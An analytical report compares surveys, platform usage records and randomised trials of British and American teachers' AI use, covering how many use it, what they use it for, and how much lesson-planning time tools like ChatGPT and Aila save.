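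Survey results also differ greatly depending on whether they count people who have tried AI only once or twice. TPT, an online marketplace where teachers buy and sell ready-made lesson materials, polled 11,500 educators around the world for a 2026 report. THE Journal's *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* (2026) takes its headline from that poll. The figure matches Bett's 80%, but it includes 22% who had tried AI once or twice, whom Bett leaves out. Excluding them would lower TPT's figure to 58%, while including them would raise Bett's to about 90%. TPT's respondents also buy or sell on its site, and nearly a fifth were administrators or support staff.

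The mix of jobs in a survey can affect its results because managers have generally been more likely than teachers to use AI. In 2023–24, nearly 60% of American school principals used AI for their work, more than twice the share among the teachers RAND surveyed. Only 626 of the 1,019 educators in Morning Consult's survey were classroom teachers. The rest were leaders, curriculum specialists and other staff, who may have raised the overall figure.

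Comparisons over time can mix several of these differences. Utecht quotes an article in the trade publication K-12 Dive that compared Gallup's 59% with 18% in a 2024 RAND survey to show how fast AI had spread. But the 18% was for teachers using AI in their classrooms, while the 59% was for educators using AI tools during a whole school year. RAND's own rise from a quarter to 53% is slower but more believable, because the subjects were the same and the question was much the same.

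The table groups the main results by the type of use measured. "Used for work" means use over a recent period or as a current habit, while "ever used for work" includes people who tried AI once and stopped.

| What the survey counted | Survey | Where | When | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekly use for work | Gallup | US | Mar–Apr 2025 | 32% |
| | Bett | UK | July 2025 | 26% |
| | Teacher Tapp | England | Nov–Dec 2025 | Over 50% |
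| | Ipsos | US | Apr–May 2026 | Up to 53% |
| | Bett | UK | June 2026 | 52% |
| Used for work | RAND | US | Spring 2025 | 53% |
| | Gallup | US | Mar–Apr 2025 | 60% |
| | Education Week | US | 2025 | 61% |
| | NEU | England | Feb 2026 | 76% |
| | Pearson | UK | 2026 | 88% |
| | Gallup | US | 2025–26 school year | 59% |
| Ever used for work | Bett | UK | July 2025 | 67% |
| | Teacher Tapp | England | Nov–Dec 2025 | 88% |
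| | TPT | Worldwide | 2026 | 80% |
| | Ipsos | US | Apr–May 2026 | 62% |
| | Bett | UK | June 2026 | 89% |
| Any use, not only for work | Center for Democracy & Technology | US | 2024–25 school year | 85% |
| | Morning Consult | US | July 2026 | 84% |

Within each group, surveys of the same country taken within a few months of one another are mostly much closer than the headlines suggest. The two widest remaining gaps are between Bett's 2025 round and Teacher Tapp's that winter. Bett found that 26% of teachers used AI weekly, compared with more than 50% for Teacher Tapp, and that 67% had ever used it, compared with 88%.

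The share of teachers who have ever used AI for work appears to be about 26 points higher in Britain than in the United States. Some of that gap may come from how the surveys recruited teachers. RAND, Gallup and Ipsos recruited at random, while Teacher Tapp, YouGov and the NEU rely on people who choose to join a panel or a union. But volunteers would have to differ greatly from other teachers to produce the whole gap, and Teacher Tapp checks its main results against surveys with random samples, so British teachers probably are more likely to have tried AI. It is less clear that they are more likely than American teachers to use it every week, because Bett's 52% falls within the range that the Ipsos answers allow.

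### Is use still growing?

Every survey with figures from before and after 2025 found a large increase in teachers' AI use. In Britain, the best-supported result is that the share of teachers who don't use AI has shrunk. Teacher Tapp, Pearson and Bett each put that share at 11% or 12%, using different samples and somewhat different questions. The NEU's figure of 24% doesn't really conflict with these, because a teacher who tried AI once and lost interest would tick "none of the above" in its survey but would not count as a never-user in Bett's.

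Most of the American growth had happened by the autumn of 2025, and the number of users has barely changed since. Bett's two rounds seem to place the British growth a year later, between the summers of 2025 and 2026, but other British surveys suggest it came earlier. By December 2025, a majority of Teacher Tapp's respondents already used AI weekly and only 12% had never used it, compared with 52% and 11% in Bett's June 2026 survey. By February 2026, 76% of the NEU's respondents used it for work, compared with Bett's 80% in June. If the surveys are comparable, nearly all the growth Bett recorded over twelve months had happened by the middle of the school year, and British use has since been almost as flat as American use.

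That assumption is very uncertain. If Teacher Tapp's panel is still ten points or more ahead of YouGov's, as it may have been in 2025, weekly AI use among Teacher Tapp's respondents would have passed 60% by June 2026, and growth would have continued through the spring. The unchanged share of teachers who never use AI is weak evidence either way. Only about one teacher in nine is in that group, so the share has almost no room to fall, and most further growth would have to come from more frequent use by existing users.

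Fewer of Bett's respondents than in 2025 expected to increase their use, which suggests a slowdown. A new weekly figure from Teacher Tapp would be a better test, because it would come from the same panel as the earlier majority. A figure above 60% in autumn 2026 would mean that use among British teachers had kept growing after the number of American users levelled off. A figure in the low fifties would mean that the rise Bett recorded was mostly over before Bett surveyed teachers again.

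## What teachers use AI for

Teachers use AI mainly to prepare lessons. Kenney reported that 76% of AI users in Bett's 2026 survey made lesson plans, worksheets or other resources with it. Fewer used it for letters and emails to parents (39%), for pupil reports (39%) and for contributions to special needs documents (13%), including the plans that give some children in England a legal right to extra support. Only 8% used it to mark or grade pupils' work.

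### What teachers report

Teacher Tapp and the NEU also asked about tasks, but each survey's percentages describe a different group. Bett's are shares of teachers who use AI, and Teacher Tapp's are shares of the slightly wider group who have ever used it for schoolwork. The NEU's look lower because they include all the teachers it surveyed, 24% of whom use no AI. Dividing the NEU's figures by 0.76 gives approximate shares of AI users, so its 41% for lesson planning becomes about 54%.

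| Task (share of AI users) | Bett, June 2026 | Teacher Tapp, Nov–Dec 2025 | NEU, Feb 2026, recalculated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Making resources | 76%, including planning | Quizzes 50%, test materials 45% | 80% |
| Planning lessons | | 54% | 54% |
| Letters to parents | 39% | 41% | |
| Pupil reports | 39% | 39% | |
| Administration in general | | | 50% |
| Special needs documents | 13% | | |
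| Teaching live lessons | | 11% | |
| Marking | 8% | 46% | 9% |

Where the surveys overlap, their results mostly agree to within a few percentage points. They match on pupil reports even though Bett asked in June, when many schools write annual reports, and Teacher Tapp asked before Christmas. Teachers therefore seem to have answered about what they had ever used AI for, rather than what they had used it for in the past few weeks.

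Marking is the exception. Wespieser gives 46% for Teacher Tapp, about five times the other two figures, but concludes in the same article that most use is not in marking. The 46% is probably a misprint, because Wespieser lists the other tasks from most to least common but puts marking between reports at 39% and live lessons at 11%. A figure of 16% would fit there, though that is a guess. Alternatively, teachers may have counted related jobs, such as writing mark schemes, as marking.

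Primary and secondary teachers use AI differently. Among Teacher Tapp's AI users, 55% of primary teachers wrote reports with it and 55% made images, while 64% of secondary teachers made quizzes, including about four in five of those teaching science or the humanities. The NEU found that the share of all teachers planning lessons with AI rose in a year from 28% to 47% in primary schools and from 26% to 34% in secondary schools. Primary teachers may gain more from a first draft because they teach many subjects, including some they know less well.

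None of these figures shows how often a teacher does a task with AI, but usage records (the logs an AI tool keeps of what people do with it) can.

### What the usage records show

The most detailed study of schoolteachers, Stanford University's *Analyzing Human-AI Interactions* (Leiva, Ribeiro and colleagues), examined more than 150,000 messages that 4,422 American teachers sent to chat assistants on SchoolAI, an education platform, in October 2024. Google's AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted a sample of the messages into three purposes (asking for information, asking for something to be done, or expressing a thought) and six topics. It used examples that people had labelled and up to ten earlier messages for context. The scheme drew partly on *How K-12 Educators Use AI* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025), which had used language models to find themes in more than 13,000 educators' conversations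 on another platform.

Just over half of the SchoolAI messages asked the assistant to make or do something, 31% asked for information and 15% expressed a thought. About two in five concerned curriculum and content. The purposes can be hard to tell apart. "What is a cotton broker?" counted as asking, while a request to explain privatisation to a class of 15-year-olds counted as doing. But as in the surveys, preparation was by far the most common use overall.

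The most common combination of purpose and topic in the records was asking for information about curriculum and content, such as a point of history or what a state's algebra standards require. The British task figures don't cover this use, and the NEU's list of tasks could miss some users, including teachers who use AI only to look things up.

Letters to parents look much less important in the records than in the surveys. Drafting emails and other professional documents made up 6.2% of the SchoolAI messages, whereas about 40% of British teachers who use AI write to parents with it. Both figures can be right, because many teachers may do this only occasionally. October may also be a quiet month for such letters.

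Martinez Claeys, Ribeiro and colleagues, in *How Highly Active K-12 Educators Are Using AI Tools Like MagicSchool*, studied a larger group over a longer period. They looked at about 87,000 American educators, the most active 5% of users on the platform MagicSchool, between May 2023 and November 2025. MagicSchool has more than 80 tools, so the researchers could sort use by the tool a teacher opened, without reading messages. A general chatbot accounted for about 18% of conversations, followed by a tool that rewrites texts, for instance to make them easier to read, and then one that gives feedback on pupils' writing. Teachers of younger children used more tools for communication and administration, while those in middle and high schools used more tools for feedback, assessment and teaching materials.

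Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published data on how university staff use it. The company analysed about 74,000 conversations from accounts with university email addresses, which took place over 11 days in late May and early June 2025, according to WBHM's *Research, curriculum and grading*. Its software picked out conversations about educators' tasks, about 1.5% of all conversations from these addresses, and matched each to an official American list of occupational tasks. Developing curricula accounted for 57% of these conversations, academic research for 13% and assessing students for 7%.

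Anthropic also estimated how often people handed whole tasks to AI. In 77% of conversations about teaching tasks, which include making materials and practice problems, the user and the AI worked together. In 49% of conversations about evaluating students and keeping their records, the AI did the task more or less alone. The closest British figures are from Teacher Tapp, where 13% of teachers had planned their latest lesson partly with AI and 1% entirely.

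These records have large gaps. Each covers one company's product, while teachers in England mostly use general tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, according to Wespieser. It is also uncertain who the users are, because MagicSchool relies on people to identify themselves as educators, and Anthropic inferred who was an educator from email addresses and conversation content. The records don't show what happened afterwards. Most SchoolAI threads contained fewer than ten messages from the teacher, who may have quickly got a good worksheet or quickly given up.

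### How often teachers come back

An earlier Stanford study of SchoolAI is the best test of whether people who start using an AI tool go on to use it weekly. It followed about 9,000 American teachers for 90 days after they joined in August or September 2024. Stanford SCALE's *Stanford Study Reveals AI’s Growing Place In K–12 Classrooms* divides them by the number of days on which they used the platform:

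| Active days out of 90 | Share of teachers |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 to 7 | 43% |
| 8 to 49 | 41% |
| 50 or more | 1% |

Stanford called the third group "regular users", but eight active days in 90 is well short of weekly use, which would take at least 13. Those eight days could also all fall in the first fortnight.

GovTech's *Stanford Study* reported that about a third of the teachers used the platform in any given week. Those who used it every week were therefore at most about a third of the total, and probably far fewer, because the teachers using it changed from week to week.

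Teachers' own reports suggest more frequent use. In Gallup's American survey the following spring, just over half of the teachers who used AI did so weekly. But the SchoolAI records don't show that teachers exaggerated. A teacher who rotates among three tools, using a different one each week, uses AI every week but looks like an occasional user in each company's records. The Stanford group also consisted entirely of new users, some of whom had only come to look around.

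In the October study, 42% of teachers started only one thread all month. This does not necessarily mean even lighter use, because a teacher can keep one thread open for weeks and use it for every task. SchoolAI's data had no times for individual messages, so Leiva and colleagues could not tell a single busy afternoon from a month of daily use. They also left out anyone active on only one day, which removed the lightest users.

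In the MagicSchool study, an educator had to use the platform on at least 52 separate days to be among the most active 5%. Someone who joined at the start, in May 2023, had about 90 school weeks to reach that total and could have done so by using it less than once a week. But many users joined much later, and a teacher who signed up in January 2025 could have used it every school week since and still fallen short.

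In England, the nearest equivalent is Aila, a free lesson-planning assistant from Oak National Academy, a public body that publishes teaching materials. By October 2025, about a year after its launch, around 42,000 users had downloaded 191,765 resources made with it, according to ImpactEd's *Oak National Academy Evaluation Report (2024-2025)* (2025). (The report gives the number of users as both 42,160 and 42,610, evidently because two digits were swapped.) That is between four and five resources per user, and one lesson can produce several, such as slides and a quiz, so the typical user may have planned only a few lessons with Aila. ImpactEd's interviews with teachers also suggested that early use was limited and mostly exploratory.

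Budai (2025) describes the same numbers as "significant adoption" in *Five key insights from our 24/25 Impact Report*, an article on Oak's website. That is a fair description of how many people tried Aila, but it gives little indication of how many kept using it.

In a trial in autumn 2025, researchers encouraged one group of primary teachers to plan with Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, for ten weeks and tracked its use each week. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* reports that 81% of that group used it at least once, but only for about 7% of lessons in an average week. Use declined as the trial went on. Aila mainly plans lessons from scratch, which teachers seldom need if they have a stock of old lessons, and many preferred other AI tools. Use of ChatGPT had also declined in the foundation's earlier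 trial.

According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter*, the 7% comes from teachers' weekly diaries rather than Aila's own records. Diaries depend on honesty, but teachers have to remember only the past week. In a twenty-lesson week, 7% is one or two lessons, which is enough to count as weekly use.

The records cannot confirm or refute Bett's 52%. The American ones don't cover British teachers, mostly predate Bett's 2026 survey, and are each limited to a single tool. They do show that most people who sign up for an AI tool for teachers don't use that tool every week. To check the 52%, someone would need to follow a random sample of British teachers across every AI product they use, including the features inside Outlook and Google Docs.

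### Whether marking is as rare as teachers say

The SchoolAI records show that none of the platform's specialised assistants, including its essay grader, attracted more than 12% of teachers in October 2024. This figure is fairly easy to compare with Bett's 8% because it counts people. The share who marked with AI in some way could be higher, since others may have pasted essays into the general chatbot.

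Most of the other records count messages or threads, so how common marking appears depends on how teachers do it. Teachers who used the essay grader often sent one message per pupil, and a typical thread contained ten messages. Assessment and feedback made up between 11% and 17% of SchoolAI messages, but that includes writing quizzes and rubrics, which British surveys would mostly count as making resources.

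The MagicSchool records are the best evidence that teachers use AI for marking more than they say. Among the heavy users who taught in middle and high schools, about 10% of threads used the tool for feedback on writing. Teachers have to enter a pupil's assignment to use this tool, so many British teachers would call this marking.

Marking can account for a tenth of threads even if few teachers use AI for it. For example, 100 teachers might each start 27 threads a term to prepare lessons. Ten of them might also use the feedback tool on one class set of 30 essays, with a separate thread for each essay. Marking would then account for 300 of the 3,000 threads, or 10%, although only one teacher in ten had used AI for it.

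What teachers mean by marking matters too. Someone who asks AI to suggest comments on an essay but decides the grade alone might say no when asked about using AI "to mark or grade". Bett's 8% may therefore leave out a good deal of feedback. Among secondary teachers in general, marking with AI is probably a minority habit but not a negligible one. The NEU put it at 10% of all secondary teachers in 2026, up from 6%. (The union calls this a doubling, but it is a rise of two-thirds.)

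### Why preparation comes first

The simplest reason is that a worksheet is easier to check than a set of marks. A teacher can read a worksheet once, correct it and give it to thirty pupils. Checking thirty marks means reading thirty essays, which is most of the work of marking them. AI saves much time on marking only if the teacher trusts its marks and skips most of the reading. That may be why the university staff in Anthropic's records rarely used AI for assessment, but often had it do the whole job when they did.

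Mistakes in marking can also do more harm. A teacher can throw away a poor worksheet before any pupil sees it, but a wrong mark can discourage a pupil or hide a gap in what they know. Anthropic also surveyed 22 early adopters of AI among staff at Northeastern University in the United States, who thought it less effective at grading than at any other task. One had tried it on students' papers and found the results "simply not good enough for me".

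Data protection probably matters less. Marking with AI usually means giving a company a pupil's work, while a worksheet on volcanoes needs no information about anyone. But pupil reports and letters to parents are also about individual children, and about two in five AI users write them with AI. 13% use it for special needs documents, which can contain medical details. Teachers can leave names out of these documents, but they can also leave them out of essays. In Teacher Tapp's survey, 24% of teachers who didn't use AI at all gave data protection as a reason, compared with 35% who thought checking the output would cancel out any time saved and 56% who worried about reliability.

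Official guidance is unlikely to be the main cause either. The Department for Education's policy on generative AI and its safety standards for AI products may make some teachers in England more cautious. But assessment was also a small part of what university staff around the world did with Claude, and English school policy doesn't apply to them.

Pupils' age makes a clearer difference. In the NEU's survey, 5% of primary teachers marked with AI, half the share of secondary teachers who did. MagicSchool's feedback tool was also much less popular with teachers of younger children. Martinez Claeys and colleagues point out that written feedback is of little use to children who are still learning to read. Young children also do much of their work by hand, so a teacher would have to photograph or type up each page before AI could mark it.

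## Trials that measured time and quality

Two large randomised trials in English schools have measured whether AI shortens lesson preparation, the job teachers most often use it for. In 2024, science teachers using ChatGPT spent 31% less time preparing than teachers who avoided AI. In 2025, primary teachers offered Oak National Academy's assistant, Aila, spent 24% less time than teachers without it. Neither trial found that lesson materials got worse, though the evidence is more limited on quality than on time. The trials did not test what pupils learned.

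### Why a survey can't settle the question

A survey can compare teachers who use AI with teachers who don't, but the two groups may differ in other ways. Suppose AI users plan for four hours a week and other teachers for three. AI might have slowed its users down, or teachers with more planning to do might have been more likely to use it. Asking users how much time they save avoids that problem, but they have to guess how long the same week would have taken without AI.

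Such guesses can be badly wrong. When Oak launched Aila, about 60 teachers estimated that it saved them around three and a half hours a week, as Booth reported in *Meet Aila, Oak Academy’s new AI assistant*. In the later trial, teachers without Aila spent three hours and 19 minutes a week on all their lesson preparation, which is less than the 60 teachers' estimated saving. Some of the 60 may have had unusually heavy planning loads, but the trial's estimate of the saving was 49 minutes.

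A randomised trial assigns the tool to teachers at random. With enough teachers, the two groups will be similar on average at the start in experience, workload, liking for software and unmeasured traits. If the group with the tool then spends less time preparing, the tool is the likely cause. Teachers also report only the hours they spent, so they don't have to estimate how much time the tool saved.

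### The ChatGPT trial

The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) and the Hg Foundation, which helps under-represented groups into technology jobs, commissioned the first trial from the National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER). *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, December 2024) reports the results. The trial covered 259 teachers at 68 state secondary schools, all of whom taught science to Years 7 and 8 (ages 11 to 13).

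NFER assigned whole schools to each group because science departments often plan together, and a teacher using ChatGPT might pass a worksheet to a colleague who was supposed to avoid the tool. Each group had 34 schools. The ChatGPT group had 129 teachers, according to EEF's *Teachers using ChatGPT*, which leaves 130 in the comparison group.

For ten weeks in the summer term of 2024, NFER encouraged the first group to use ChatGPT, and no other generative AI, as much as they could for their Year 7 and 8 science lessons. These teachers also got an online guide by the consultancy Bain & Company to tasks such as finding activity ideas, adapting materials and writing practice questions. The comparison group agreed to use no generative AI for those lessons but could use textbooks, colleagues and websites as usual. This probably changed little for them, since very few of the teachers had planned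 with AI before. NFER told both groups not to do any extra planning for the trial.

The study plan, *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* by Roy, Aston and colleagues, explains how NFER measured preparation time. Each week, teachers recorded in an online diary how long they had spent preparing that week's lessons. They included evenings and weekends but left out teaching, marking and administration. If a teacher missed one or two weeks in a five-week block, the researchers filled the gaps with that teacher's average for the other weeks. Schools received £100 for each teacher who completed all ten diaries. The main comparison used only weeks six to ten, because the researchers expected teachers to lose time while learning to use ChatGPT.

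In those weeks, teachers in the ChatGPT group spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing, compared with 81.5 in the comparison group, a difference of 25.3 minutes, or 31%. Teachers used ChatGPT for about a third of the lessons, usually for one or two activities such as a quiz. They reported putting the time they saved into other planning and teaching tasks, or working less.

### What the 25 minutes means

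Bett's 2025 report takes this figure from the trial, but Bett's download page wrongly attached it to the 34% of AI users who said their workload had fallen. NFER's average covers everyone it asked to use ChatGPT, including anyone who saved no time, while Bett's 34% had all noticed a benefit.

The 25-minute saving also covers only part of a teacher's week. Poet and Aston report in *Teachers’ use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time* that the average participant taught Year 7 and 8 science for about five hours a week. Scaling the saving up to a full timetable would be a guess, because older classes have exam syllabuses and may need different preparation.

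Nor is the figure as exact as its decimal point suggests. NFER planned the trial to detect a change of two hours over five weeks, which is 24 minutes a week. A trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size has a margin of error of about

(1.96 ÷ 2.8) × 24 = 17 minutes.

If the trial was about as precise as planned, the true saving could be anywhere from under ten minutes to just over forty. NFER recruited more teachers than planned, which should have narrowed that range somewhat.

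The size of the saving is also a little surprising given how seldom teachers used ChatGPT. The comparison group spent 81.5 minutes preparing about five hours of teaching, or 16 minutes per hour taught. If the whole saving came from the third of lessons that used ChatGPT, it was

25.3 ÷ (5 × ⅓) = 15 minutes per hour taught.

That would be nearly all the preparation for an average lesson. The most likely explanation is that teachers used ChatGPT for lessons that needed more work than average. Science departments often have a stock of slides, so many lessons need almost no preparation and a few need a lot.

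But the diaries may have exaggerated the difference. Teachers knew which group they were in, and someone who has spent a term with a supposedly time-saving tool may round 50 minutes down to 45. The study plan also warned that teachers told to avoid AI might become demoralised. Random allocation makes the groups similar at the start, but it doesn't prevent differences in how they fill in their diaries.

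The researchers also registered the trial late. Researchers usually put their plans on a public register before they start, so that they can't look at the data first and then pick the outcome that came out best. The entry in ISRCTN's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (2024) dates from July 2024, when the trial was nearly over. The delay probably did no harm, because NFER had worked out how many teachers to recruit from data on preparation time, so it had presumably chosen that outcome by the spring. EEF's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* gives the time result a high security rating, meaning the foundation is highly confident in it.

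The bigger limit now is that the trial tested old models. NFER chose the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 when the study began and gained limited access to GPT-4o during it. OpenAI has since replaced both models. In summer 2024, ChatGPT struggled with the diagrams that science teachers need, and its prose was too dense for many 11-year-olds unless the teacher specified a reading age. Current models should do better on both counts. NFER's *Using ChatGPT in lesson preparation* reasonably describes the trial as a "useful benchmark".

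Better models won't necessarily save teachers more time today, because the trial compared using ChatGPT with using no AI, and few British teachers still work without AI. For a school where most staff already use a chatbot, it is more useful to know whether another tool or some training would save additional time.

### The Aila trial

NFER's second trial came closer to addressing that question, because it let the comparison group use any AI except Aila. It involved 464 teachers of pupils aged 7 to 11. Tes' *Oak’s AI tool cuts planning time but mixed views on effectiveness* (2026) covered the results on 6 October. The Education Endowment Foundation lists 108 schools in its press release but 86 on its project page, which is probably the original target.

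A teacher gives Aila a year group, subject and topic. Aila suggests a learning objective from the National Curriculum and some activities, and the teacher refines the plan. Aila also searches Oak's library for similar lessons, according to *Oak National Academy*, a government description written when the tool ran on GPT-4o. NFER asked both groups not to look for new resources on Oak's website during the trial, so that Oak's library would not affect the comparison.

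| | ChatGPT trial | Aila trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When | Summer term 2024 | Autumn term 2025 |
| Teachers | 259 | 464 |
| Lessons covered | Science, ages 11 to 13 | All subjects, ages 7 to 11 |
| Comparison group | No generative AI | Any AI except Aila |
| Weekly preparation with the tool | 56.2 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Weekly preparation without it | 81.5 minutes | 3 hours 19 minutes |
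| Average saving | 25.3 minutes (31%) | 49 minutes (24%) |
| Lessons that used the tool | About a third | About 7% |

The smaller percentage does not show that Aila is worse than ChatGPT. A comparison group with access to other AI tools should be harder to beat than one with none. The trials also used different teachers, subjects and models.

Hills and Henkel (2026), in *Can AI give teachers their Sunday nights back?*, write that "the entire saving came from just 7% of lessons". That is an inference, and it requires very large savings per lesson. In a twenty-lesson week, 7% is 1.4 lessons, so each lesson planned with Aila would have to save

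49 ÷ 1.4 = 35 minutes,

while the average lesson took comparison teachers only about ten minutes to prepare. This is possible if teachers kept Aila for new lessons, since one on an unfamiliar topic could easily take an hour. John Roberts, Oak's interim chief executive, gave Hills and Henkel much the same explanation and said that the saving was greatest for teachers new to the job.

But some of the 49 minutes saved may not have come from using Aila, because the trial measured the effect of encouraging teachers to plan with it. A teacher who found Aila unsuitable, for example, may have gone back to ChatGPT and used it more than before. The diaries could also be biased in the same way as in the ChatGPT trial. On the other hand, 19% of the Aila group never opened it. If those teachers saved no time and all the savings came from using Aila, the rest saved an average of 49 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 60 minutes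 a week.

The Education Endowment Foundation also reports that teachers who used Aila more saved more time. This finding is weaker than the main one because teachers were offered Aila at random but chose how much to use it. Heavy users may have been quick with software, or had more lessons to plan from scratch and so more time to save. The same caution applies to the ChatGPT trial's finding that teachers who used the tool for more lessons and did well in a quiz on the guide spent less time preparing.

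Aila saved teachers time on average, but fewer than one in five felt that it had meaningfully changed their teaching or planning. In Schools Week's *AI needs to fit around how teachers work* (2026), Roberts argued for finding out where AI "genuinely helps teachers". In the trial, Aila seems to have helped teachers, especially new ones, mainly with new lessons.

### Quality, errors and checking

Because a tool could save time by producing worse lessons, both trials also had independent teachers judge the materials. For the ChatGPT trial, NFER planned to have five experienced science teachers rank 40 sets of lesson resources from best to worst without knowing which group each set came from. The rankings showed no difference between the groups.

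This result is only partly reassuring, and the foundation itself advised caution about it. Teachers chose which lessons to send in and probably sent their best, and NFER received fewer than it had hoped for. Even without these problems, a sample of 40 would be small. If 20 lessons came from each group, the comparison would miss a real difference more than half the time unless a lesson from the better group beat one from the other group at least two times in three. The panel's findings therefore largely rule out a collapse in quality, but not a modest decline.

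The Aila trial found that lessons from the Aila group were "no worse" than the others. Oak's own earlier research was more favourable. In *How is Aila impacting teacher lesson planning practices, workload and expertise?*, Benton drew on a survey and interviews with people who already used Aila, and reported that lesson plans made with it were generally high-quality. Teachers who disliked the plans had presumably stopped using Aila by then, so the trial is much better evidence.

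Ranking lessons doesn't produce an error rate. A panel may rank a lively worksheet above a dull one without noticing that the lively one gives the wrong boiling point. If both groups made the same number of mistakes, their ranks would be level even if that number was high. To measure errors, specialists would have to check each resource line by line and count the mistakes.

The diaries counted the time teachers spent checking, so the savings already account for the checking they did, but not for the checking they skipped. If all the savings came from lessons made with AI, another 15 minutes of checking for each hour taught with ChatGPT would have eliminated the gain, as would another 35 minutes for each lesson planned with Aila. A science teacher can read through a ten-question quiz in far less time than that, so teachers who know their subject would probably keep most of the saving.

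In both trials, teachers with less confidence in their subject saved the most time. Poet and Aston point out that checking may also take these teachers longer, because they have to look things up rather than rely on memory. If they skipped the checks, they saved part of that time by accepting less accuracy. The teachers with the most to gain from AI planning are also the most likely to pass on its errors, and an average across all teachers doesn't show this.

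New teachers learn partly by working out how to explain a topic and in what order. A tool that writes the plan may remove some of that practice, as well as reducing accuracy. The foundation raised this concern about lost practice with Aila, but ten weeks is too short to test it.

### Whether pupils learn more

AI planning could help pupils by improving lessons, or by saving teachers time that they then spend on something else that helps. The foundation originally asked for pupils' attainment to be the main outcome of the ChatGPT trial. The trial measured preparation time instead, and NFER gives the reasons in its study plan.

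The researchers calculated that they would need 156 schools to detect a rise in science scores of 0.2 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread. But only a third or so of a standard science test would cover topics taught that term. An improvement of 0.2 on those topics would therefore appear as about 0.07 on the whole test. The number of schools needed grows with the square of the precision required, so detecting the smaller effect would take roughly

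156 × (0.2 ÷ 0.07)² ≈ 1,270 schools.

Any effect of one ChatGPT quiz in every third lesson is probably small. A trial that used a test written for the term's topics, or that lasted a full year, would need a far smaller sample. Linking teachers' use of AI to pupils' learning would take a study of this kind. Until someone runs one, it would be wrong to claim either that AI planning raises attainment or that it does harm.

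Research on pupils' own use of AI doesn't fill the gap, because a pupil who has a chatbot write an essay skips the thinking that the essay was for, while a pupil whose teacher has a chatbot write the essay question still has to answer it. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (Education Week, 2026) reports that a Stanford review found 1,686 papers on AI in education, of which only 52, about 3%, could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently.

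The same distinction applies to a trial of Maths-Whizz, an adaptive tutoring program that pupils aged about six to ten used for up to an hour a week (Aston, Sahasranaman and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation of Whizz Education*). It also applies to three trials that EEF plans for spring and summer 2027, which will test whether AI helps teenagers with maths homework, science revision and biology, and when it leads them to hand over thinking they should do themselves.

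### The government's testbed

At the Bett show, the education secretary, Bridget Phillipson, announced £23 million to turn a nine-month pilot into a four-year "EdTech testbed", Schools Week reported. More than 1,000 schools and colleges in England are to try out classroom technology, including AI tools. The Department for Education planned to start the testbed in September 2026.

The programme has two stages, according to EEF's *New partnership with the Department for Education to build the evidence base*. A contractor will first run up to 100 rapid evaluations. The most promising products will then go into up to 15 randomised trials or similarly rigorous studies, for which the foundation will pay £7 million. For 15 studies, that is about £470,000 each, slightly more than the £433,589 it granted for the Aila project, so these studies could be similar in size.

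The second stage matters because some products will do well in the first by chance. If 100 useless products each went through a standard statistical test, two or three would still appear to help. A larger trial would rule out most of those.

Lucas reported in *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'* (2026) that a pilot backed by the department found many technology companies make claims about their products, but most of the claims are "impossible to substantiate".

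The department has said that the testbed will analyse effects on teachers' workload as well as on pupils, including those with special needs. The findings will depend heavily on how it measures workload. Diaries like NFER's count the hours spent on a task, while a survey might ask whether teachers feel less overloaded, and a product could improve one without the other. The foundation's announcement lists "reducing workload" as a priority but gives no measure for it and no date for results. A four-year programme that began in September 2026 would run until 2030, and by then companies will have replaced most of the AI products that schools use today, probably several times.

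A more specific answer should come sooner from a trial described in EEF's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend*. The trial will run in further education and sixth-form colleges from February to May 2027 and test whether a short guide to Copilot cuts planning time. Both groups of departments may use AI, but only one gets the guide, so the trial will measure what the guide adds for teachers who already have the tools. Researchers will use weekly diaries again but will also observe lessons. One weakness is that the Behavioural Insights Team wrote the guide and will also evaluate it, whereas NFER did not help make Aila or ChatGPT.

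## Workload and working hours

In Bett's 2026 survey, 51% of the teachers who use AI said it had eased their workload, but only 35% said they worked fewer hours because of it. Workload is how heavy the work seems to the person doing it, so a teacher can feel less stretched without working fewer hours. Kenney reports that workload had not changed for 40% of users and had grown for 9%, while 55% worked the same hours as before and 4% worked more. The remaining 6% presumably didn't know whether their hours had changed.

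AI users made up 80% of the sample. About 41% of all UK teachers credit AI with a lighter workload and 28% with a shorter working week.

### How the answers have changed

| Effect of AI on workload | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lighter | 32% | 34% | 51% |
| Heavier | 9% | 3% | 9% |

Government Technology's *Over 40 per cent of teachers feel like 'cheats' using AI* presented the 2025 answers as "meaningful reductions in administrative burden". In early June 2026, Bett reviewed its first two rounds and called workload "the clearest win". That was generous, because the two-point rise in the share of teachers reporting a lighter workload was within the margin of error. The share reporting a heavier workload did fall by more than chance could easily explain, but it was back at 9% in the survey that began two weeks after Bett's article.

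The rise from 34% to 51% is more impressive. Its margin of error is about 5 points, so chance can't explain it. The 2025 figure may be lower partly because it includes people who had tried AI only once or twice, most of whom would have noticed no effect. Adding such people to the 2026 figure would lower it to about 45%, still well above 34%.

The share of AI users with a lighter workload could have risen because they use AI more often, even if AI became no more helpful. On the more likely reading of Bett's figures, 39% of AI users were weekly users in 2025 and 65% were in 2026. Suppose that in both years 74% of weekly users and 9% of the others had a lighter workload. The overall share would then have risen from 34% to 51% with no change in how much AI helped either group. The 74% and 9% are invented to fit the overall shares, but they aren't absurd.

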